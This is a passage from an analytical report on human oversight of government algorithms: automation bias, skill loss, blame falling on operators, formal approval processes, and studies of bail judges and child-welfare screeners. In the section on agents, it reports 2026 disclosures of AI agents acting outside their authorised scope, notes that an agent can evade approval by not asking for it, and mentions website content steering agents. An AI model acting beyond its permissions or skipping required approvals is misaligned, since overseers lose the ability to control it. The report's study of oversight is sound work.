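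Appeals also help only the people who make them. Citron cites a 1998 newspaper report that more than 70 percent of paternity findings in Los Angeles County were made by default, and that over 20 percent of those defaults involved innocent people. Those who do appeal may face a hearing officer who also trusts the computer. Citron recommends training hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the system's output.

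US courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely benefit of extra safeguards against the government's costs. Suppose a claimant stands to lose $5,000, and an expert would charge $50,000 to find the fault in the code. That looks far too expensive for one hearing, but if the same fault affects 1,000 such claimants, finding it would protect $5 million. Citron wants courts to also count the benefit to the other claimants, which would make appeals a better way to find faulty rules.

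### Staff who still know how to do the work

The last of the four arguments comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined what happens to the operators of an industrial plant once machines run it. The designers leave the operators to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. But operators need practice to stay good at controlling the plant, so after months of watching, a once-expert operator may have become an inexperienced one. The operator then has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

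Bainbridge described several kinds of loss. Physical skills fade, so an operator who used to bring the plant smoothly to a new setting now overshoots and has to correct. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant works when they seldom use that knowledge. And they need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone called in by an alarm has no time to do so. She also warned that the automated plants of her day depended on operators trained in manual control, and that later generations would not have this training.

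Monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display where very little happens. Rojas's plan to have staff monitor networks continuously would therefore need good automatic alarms, and somebody to notice when they failed.

When software fails in a benefits office, staff usually have hours or days to work out what happened, unlike operators in a chemical plant, so losing quick reflexes matters less than forgetting the rules. But a caseworker who has not calculated an entitlement for three years may not notice that the system has got one wrong. The Eno Center for Transportation's *AI and the State DOT Workforce* raises the same concern about state transport departments, that heavy reliance on automation may gradually erode the expertise needed to find and correct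 AI failures. In Oklahoma, an engineer who only read model outputs might in time become a poor judge of bridges, and the final human decision that Underwood wants would then be less useful.

Bainbridge's argument is also hard to use in defense of case-by-case approval, because clicking "approve" on a finished decision gives a reviewer little practice in making one. Staff have to do some of the work themselves to stay competent.

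An agency can keep its caseworkers in practice without giving up automation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A benefits agency could take a random sample of claims and have caseworkers decide them before they see the system's answer. This would keep up their skills and show how often they and the system disagree. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses.

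Practicing on samples keeps staff skilled, but an agency also needs enough of them to take over if its system fails. According to Citron, Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 percent after it automated benefits. If a system like that broke down, the remaining staff could be far too few to process the claims by hand, however skilled they were. An agency that plans to fall back on people has to decide how much of the work they could cover, and for how long.

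### Agents that act beyond their instructions

An AI agent can also take an action its operators didn't intend, before anyone has a chance to reject it.

Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology office, spent months trying to recover a tax refund from the District of Columbia before giving the job to an AI agent. According to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, the agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. Gleason had not yet confirmed that the refund would arrive. She also pointed out that an agent with a user's login may have the same access as the user, even if the user wants it to do only a few tasks. An agent with a caseworker's login could presumably change payments as well as read files.

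Rojas recommends giving agents minimal privileges and said he would not want to give one his own, MeriTalk reports. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal warned that material an agent picks up from a website can influence how it carries out its task. He recommended controls outside the agent and its model, including a gateway that monitors what goes in and out, and a "kill switch" that the employees responsible for the agent can use.

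Precautions such as restricted privileges are sensible, and for routine work they may do more good than a person approving every step. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Restrictions protect a government agency only while they hold, so the agency can't treat a list of permissions as proof of what an AI agent will do. It also has to test the restrictions and monitor the AI agent from outside.

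Human approval can fail in the same way. If the agent is supposed to ask before it stops a payment, the safeguard works only if the agent asks. The agency would do better to have the payment system block the change until an official signs it. The official could still approve a bad decision, but the agent could not bypass the approval by failing to ask for it.

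## The case against relying on case-by-case review

Requiring an official to sign off on a payment system's decisions protects people only if the official notices a bad decision before signing it. A third group in this debate doubts that officials usually will, but doesn't want the software to decide alone. They want an agency to show that the whole system, including the reviewer, works before using it on real cases. This is *institutional oversight*, the control of a system as a whole through justification, testing, public approval and audit.

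Green (2022) makes the fullest version of the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He first looked at what governments expect reviewers to do.

### What 41 policies expect of reviewers

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic and news coverage of AI regulation. He also gathered documents on two controversial kinds of US risk score, those that criminal courts use and the one at the child-maltreatment hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. He kept the 41 documents that officially required human oversight of government algorithms or gave official guidance on it. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance and ten concerned the risk scores. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, which is case-by-case review.

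He then read each document for its central principle and grouped those that relied on the same key words.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Objection from Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An agency can add a token reviewer and escape the restriction |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override the system in the wrong cases |
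| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

Twelve of the laws in the first group let people request human review of an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on the person harmed to complain, and many won't know how. The documents in the third group suggest that in a meaningful review, the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and also weighs other information.

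The counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the 14 documents in the second group concern risk scores that he chose for being controversial.

### Why he thinks the policies do harm

His first conclusion is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. In the experiments and field studies he cites, people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice. A later section examines these studies.

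The second conclusion is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called the same algorithm a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

The US case *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* shows the problem more clearly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when choosing a sentence. The court knew the score had weaknesses, so it relied on judges' discretion and required a list of known concerns to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. But Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. In his view,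 the court should have examined the score's quality and whether a score should affect sentences at all.

He applies the same reasoning to overrides. If an agency trusts a system so little that it expects staff to override it often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

The second conclusion has weaker evidence than the first. The examples show officials citing human review to defend a system, but not that they would have abandoned it without that defense. The second conclusion also depends less than the first on reviewers doing their job badly. Green thinks even effective review would let agency leaders avoid responsibility for choosing an unjust system.

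### The operator who takes the blame

If a reviewer approves a system's mistake, the reviewer's name is on the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a key tank, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human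 error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's own automatic braking was off because Uber's software was in control. Within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper predicts that hospitals will likewise blame nurses who fail to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice.

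The driver may have been partly at fault, since she was reportedly streaming a television show. *What's my role?* (2024), which examines who was responsible for the crash, blames her for not watching the road properly. But it also finds that Uber hadn't monitored her attention because it underestimated how much people relax when they trust automation. Green would likewise hold reviewers accountable only as far as anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

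Elish limits her idea to how the public assigns blame, leaving out legal liability, and she describes a case where operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators couldn't see the fault, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Because Elish chose well-known accidents, her cases can't show how often operators take undue blame.

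Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to use it.

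Better records could make such disputes easier to settle. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on disaster-response technology, suggests logging what operators could see when they approved something, as well as the decision itself. If the log showed that the screen had only a company's name and an "approve" button, it would be hard to accuse the official of carelessness.

### An agent that suspends carriers

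Green proposes that before agencies use a high-stakes system, they should justify it in writing, with evidence, and then get public approval.

In a hypothetical plan, FMCSA uses an AI agent to deal with chameleon carriers. The agent compares new registrations with old records, requests documents from companies and proposes suspensions. An official has one day to approve each one. A law against "solely" automated decisions would not stop this plan, because a person signs every suspension.

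In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this decision at all. Some uses are off limits no matter how accurate the software is, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. Suspending trucking companies probably isn't one of them. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

Green would let an algorithm make most or all of the decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. When decisions need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Green therefore accepts full automation in some cases, and he mainly objects to agencies automating decisions, or adding a human reviewer, without evidence.

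FMCSA would probably have to split its plan in two. An agent might handle the question of whether a carrier has the required insurance, which is close to yes-or-no. Deciding whether one company is a disguise for another depends on motive and on how the businesses are connected, so people would keep making that decision unless the agency could show that the agent helps.

To show this, the agency needs cases with known answers, and GAO's search for chameleons didn't produce any. Investigators would have to examine a random sample of the companies the agent flags, along with some it passes, to find out what it misses. Suppose they find that 150 of 200 flagged companies are chameleons and 50 are sound businesses. If the agent acted alone, a quarter of its suspensions would be wrong.

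Next, the agency has to show that the official's approval does some good. Green recommends testing this in experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal flaws in the design, and then with the staff who would do the work. In this case, different groups of officials could judge the same 200 files without knowing the correct answers. The results below are invented.

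| Who decides | Chameleons suspended (of 150) | Sound companies suspended (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 150 | 50 |
| Officials who see the agent's proposal first | 135 | 40 |
| Officials who decide first, then see the proposal | 130 | 15 |
| Officials without the agent | 100 | 15 |

Given these results, FMCSA could not present its original plan as a safeguard. Officials who approve or reject the agent's proposals would still suspend 40 of the 50 sound companies. If they made a preliminary decision first, they would suspend only 15. Compared with officials working without the agent, they would also catch 30 more chameleons without wrongly suspending any more companies.

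Officials in an experiment are likely to take more care than officials with 60 files due by evening. That is a good reason for another of Green's requirements, a plan to monitor the reviewers after launch. FMCSA might track how often officials override the agent and whether they treat some groups of owners more harshly than others.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and seeks approval. For cities, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses a published report at an open meeting before deciding. For federal agencies, he suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure used for regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how its final rule responds to them, and courts can check whether it did so.

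Commenters may know things the agency doesn't. A small carrier might explain that it bought its trucks second-hand from a company that FMCSA had closed, so its vehicle numbers match even though the owners have never met. FMCSA could add such companies to its test. But Green also wants the source code and training data to be open, and a chameleon carrier could study them to avoid a match.

Notice and comment is also weaker than a council vote, because the agency has to answer objections but still makes the final decision about its own system.

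### Whether any design of review can work

Some forms of review may work even if the average results are poor. In the invented experiment, review of the same files looks nearly worthless under one procedure and valuable under another, and an average of the two would hide the difference. Green says that whether review can be improved is an open empirical question, and he thinks having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer is promising. He wants agencies to assume that review doesn't work until they have evidence that it does.

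He doubts that better design could fix everything. Agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people, then ask those people to check the predictions, which can be harder than making them. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies also want consistency from algorithms and flexibility from reviewers, so it is often unclear what counts as a good override.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three ways it can do so: a person can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. The third is the most demanding, but a reviewer who falls short of it may still be worth having if they catch the errors that would do the most serious harm.

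They also say that a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, have the authority and skill to act, and have an action that is feasible in the circumstances. These requirements help explain two cases from the previous section, and the difference between those cases would be lost in a finding that "people can't oversee algorithms". Staff at the child-maltreatment hotline had both the information and the authority to act on it, while Colorado's benefits workers noticed faults they couldn't fix.

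Still, this is a framework, and it doesn't show that oversight designed this way reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to leave the work to the other. That is useful to know before launch, but they didn't measure whether people in any of the four settings caught more errors afterwards.

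In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the reviewer had training and that there is a stop button, which is cheap but doesn't show that anyone would press the button in time. The alternative is an experiment in which reviewers monitor a system for a set period, to test whether they detect its errors, intervene when they should and override it correctly. That takes specialists and money, and the results may not carry over to another office. They suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

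Suspending a business is serious enough that an experiment seems necessary even if a plan passes every item on the checklist. The hypothetical FMCSA plan could do that and still produce the 40 wrongful suspensions. The checklist would be more useful as a first filter. If it showed that officials saw only a score, the agency could redesign the screen before spending money on an experiment.

Agents that take many steps are harder to review, because an official who approves the last step may know little about the earlier ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for setting limits on an agent before deployment, in addition to reviewing what it does. For example, FMCSA could cap the number of suspensions in a day, so that a bad data update couldn't close a thousand companies overnight. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper argues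 that if reviewing an agent's actions isn't effective enough alone, the Act would oblige the provider to design the agent so that people can set limits in advance.

### Who would do the work, and how long it would take

Under institutional oversight, the agency that wants a system also writes the report supporting it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that human overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, which could apply as much to the officials who assess a system as to those who review its cases. An outside body such as GAO could run the experiment, but it would need staff and access to the files. City councils rarely have experts in how people use software. Trade associations can pay someone to comment on a proposed rule, while a company with five trucks may never hear of it. Green himself says that strong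 public participation is still an open challenge.

Public approval could also become the kind of false comfort he criticises. A council that approves every report it receives is no more of a check than an official who approves every suspension, and it gives the agency a better excuse. Even careful approval of the system as a whole doesn't establish whether the agent decided a particular carrier's case correctly, so a suspended carrier still needs an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

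Green doesn't estimate how long his process would take. It would almost certainly delay a launch by more than hiring reviewers would, but that delay happens once, while case review adds time to every case. Suppose an agent would save ten days on each of 10,000 cases a year, and requiring an official's approval would reduce that to eight. Waiting a year for the assessment would add 100,000 days of delay across all cases. Approval would add 20,000 days a year, so it would take five years to cause the same total delay. If the assessment took three months, approval would cause as much delay after 15 months.

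This comparison favors case review by assuming that the system works. At the error rate of Colorado's benefits system, another three months of testing could have prevented as many as 33,000 errors. The comparison also favors institutional oversight, because the assessment may show that the agency should keep its reviewers, and the agency would then pay for both.

Saini would object that unsafe trucks stay on the road during the wait. Green would have people keep making the decisions by default, which doesn't help if no one is checking the companies at all. But he would require the full process only for high-stakes uses. FMCSA could let the agent compare records and request documents immediately, and withhold only its power to suspend.

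Updates are harder to deal with because a vendor may replace an AI model several times a year, and the evidence for the old model may not hold for the new one. Langer and colleagues leave open whether an agency should repeat its tests after every update or change of staff. If each update required a new round of public comment, the agency might still be collecting comments on a model that its vendor had withdrawn. FMCSA could instead test each new version on fresh files with known answers, and seek public comment again only when the results got worse or the agency wanted to give the agent more power.

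## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

An agency that tests each new version of its software can also test whether its reviewers override the system's wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. Reviewers who reliably do both are worth having if the agency can afford them, while reviewers who do neither add little but delay. Green assumes that review fails until an agency shows otherwise, while officials who promise always to keep a person involved assume that it works.

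### What a reviewer corrects and what a reviewer spoils

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them (2 percent) wrong. A reviewer checks every claim, catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 1 percent of the correct decisions. Each claim has only two possible results, so reversing a wrong decision always makes it right.

| | Before review | Reviewer reverses | Wrong after review |
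|---|---|---|---|
| System was wrong | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| System was right | 9,800 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 198 | 198 |

The agency has paid a reviewer to read 10,000 files, and the number of errors has fallen from 200 to 198. The reviewer still does far better than chance. Reversing 198 claims at random would correct about four wrong decisions and spoil about 194 right ones, leaving 390 errors. The improvement is small because there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of needless reversals offsets most of the corrections.

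If the reviewer wrongly reversed 2 percent of the correct decisions instead of 1 percent, that would create 196 new errors. The total after review would be 296, and the agency would have done better to skip the review. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses, then review reduces the number of errors only if

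*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, *r* has to stay below about 1.02 percent.

The same reviewer would be very valuable with a bad system. If 20 percent of the outputs were wrong, the reviewer would correct 1,000 of 2,000 errors and add only 80. Review of this quality could have done a lot of good in Michigan, which later reversed most of its automated fraud findings. If only 1 percent of the outputs were wrong, the reviewer would correct 50 errors and add 99. An agency that buys better software and keeps its old review procedure could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, unless its reviewers also become more careful about overriding the software.

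These totals treat all errors as equally bad. If the 100 corrected decisions were wrongful refusals and the 98 new errors were small overpayments, many agencies would accept the exchange. But the corrected errors could also be the less serious ones. Agencies can easily collect the share of outputs that reviewers override, but it doesn't show whether the overrides improve decisions. In the example it is just under 2 percent, and it would be the same for the person who picked claims at random.

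### People and AI together in the laboratory

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

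The results are in standard deviations, so that experiments using different scales can be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the loss was 0.27.

These findings give both sides some support. An agency that now decides every case by hand would probably make better decisions if its staff had AI advice. For an agency whose software could decide by itself, the relevant comparison is between the software alone and the software with a reviewer, and that result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people beat the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI beat people.

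Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This supports Green's worry about asking people to check a system that predicts better than they do.

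The averages don't apply directly to a benefits office, because participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and results varied widely between experiments. Someone judging a hotel review also can't phone the guest or look up an old file, as a caseworker could. The loss of 0.54 is best read as a warning about reviewers who have no more information than the system.

### Whether current language models change the result

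Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This loss is larger than in 2024, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may be chance.

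This evidence also has weaknesses. Fewer than one comparison in ten tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. "Performance" includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The analysis leaves out work that hasn't passed peer review, so it probably reflects models from a year or two ago better than those on sale in late 2026.

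In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 result is firmer, but it is a correlation between studies, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the result holds up, FMCSA might get more from an auditor who phones a carrier about a suspicious address than from one who rereads everything the software has read.

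The evidence on explanations has also changed. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could mean explanations help people use good advice, but it doesn't show that they help people notice bad advice.

### Judges who can overrule a risk score

Bail hearings provide evidence from real decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

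Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by comparing equal numbers of released defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants came before judges more or less at random. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The researchers estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, partly from what happened when more lenient judges released similar people. They compared that estimate with the record of the 80 the judge released. Because both groups are the same size, a judge can't do better in this comparison just by jailing more people.

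Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges, who beat the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

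A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly either shown or not shown the recommendation from a score based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when it was not shown and about 25 percent when it was. Seeing the recommendation didn't measurably change the judge's accuracy.

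In Dane County, though, the score alone did worse than the judge because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge, but that result is a poor guide to current models. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, so the findings are provisional. Taken at face value, the results mean that removing the judge would have improved decisions in the mid-Atlantic city and made them worse in Dane County. An agency can't tell which place it resembles without measuring its own decisions.

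Errors are harder to identify in sentencing because people disagree about what counts as one. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences after a risk score was introduced, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. According to the working-paper version, judges were consistently lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. That leniency is a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, but a judge who considers a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old would call it correct. The bail comparison is fairer to the algorithm because the law required those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

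In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in several fields and concluded that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If a court adopts a score but leaves judges free to ignore it, their decisions will probably not change much.

### Accepting too much, too little or only what fits

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or may act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and disregard good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania have overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool that the state introduced in 2020. The state therefore gets roughly the decisions it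 would have had without the tool.

A recommendation can influence a reviewer even when it contains no new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges, who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If the defendant later commits a crime, the judge can presumably point to the recommendation, but only if the judge followed it.

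People may also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group, a tendency known as *selective adherence*. In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

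Average accuracy can conceal differences between groups. If reviewers catch 60 percent of wrongful refusals in one group of claimants and 30 percent in another group with the same number of wrongful refusals, the overall catch rate is 45 percent, but reviewers miss 70 percent of the wrongful refusals in the second group. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where Albright found that judges followed the recommendations to different degrees, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

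Reviewers are also bad at stopping a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow each. In an early conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that rate as 55 percent for both.

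The participants rejected a lot of advice, but they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

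Reviewers may miss discrimination partly because it is hard to see in one file. A loan officer can see that the system refused a particular woman, but not that it refuses women like her more often than similar men. Someone who examines a thousand decisions together can see this pattern quite easily. This is a good reason to test for discrimination across the whole system, even where reviewers are good at catching other errors.

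HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a related experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices tended to reflect the bias in the advice. The researchers simulated the suggestions to control the amount of bias, so the experiment did not test any current model.

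### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The main evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had distorted. The county introduced the score, which runs from 1 to 20, in August 2016. The highest-risk reports also carried a "mandatory" label, which a screener could override only with a supervisor's approval.

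De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports. Screeners called for investigations into 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. This suggests that the screeners had noticed real danger in the underscored families' homes.

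The screeners did take the tool into account. Among reports for which the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the county introduced the tool to 71 percent after, while the overall share stayed at about 45 percent. Staff seem to have used the score to choose which families to visit, but relied on their own information when the two conflicted. The results for the Pennsylvania sentencing judges and the European experiment, in which participants followed 55 percent of the advice, show no similar ability to tell good advice from bad.

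The study's data are not enough to complete the table of errors at the start of this section. Screeners sent most of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation, though some of those families may have needed a visit because of what the caller said. Screeners also closed about a third of all the mandatory reports. Some of those decisions were presumably wrong, but the county would not have sent anyone to find out. Except at the top of the scale, there was no clear sign that screeners discounted scores that were too high.

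The recalculated score isn't a perfect measure of a child's risk either. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the first calculation. Because the study was retrospective, it also couldn't isolate why the screeners did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

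### What good reviewers have to work with

The Allegheny screeners could check a score against the call and the family's records. Independent information of this kind also seems to explain the difference between good and bad bail judges. Angelova and colleagues found that both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They then built a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the risk tool's data. The good judges made better decisions than the algorithm predicted, which suggests that they knew something useful that wasn't in the data. The bad judges made worse decisions than predicted, so whatever else they considered was hurting their decisions.

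A survey suggested that the good judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the bad ones to demographic factors such as race. Extra information therefore helps only if it is relevant, and an agency may need to teach its reviewers what to look for. The design of the screen matters too. The Allegheny tool showed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have led staff to trust the summary on the screen and stop checking the records.

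Reviewers also need time to use the information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on automated advice. They say the time screeners had to inspect the records probably contributed to the good results, but they could not vary that time, so the hotline study does not show how many minutes a case needs.

Rare errors make review harder even when reviewers have plenty of time. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors must wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions to fix more errors than they introduce. Bainbridge's point about attention also applies, since the reviewer would go through hundreds of correctly decided files between errors. An agency could mix in test files with known errors, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches.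 This would keep reviewers alert and give the agency an estimate of *c*. The estimate might be too high, because the test files would make errors more common than in ordinary work. Test files with correct decisions would give an estimate of *r*.

Feedback can mislead reviewers when it covers only one kind of mistake. Bail judges hear when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that the bad judges overreacted to this feedback. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. Benefits reviewers may be misled in the opposite direction, toward approval, because people complain about wrongful refusals and seldom about overpayments. To correct for this, an agency would have to investigate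 a random sample of both approvals and refusals and tell reviewers what it found.

Reviewers have to be free to disagree with the system, and outside pressure can reduce that freedom. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions, since misconduct by defendants changed little.

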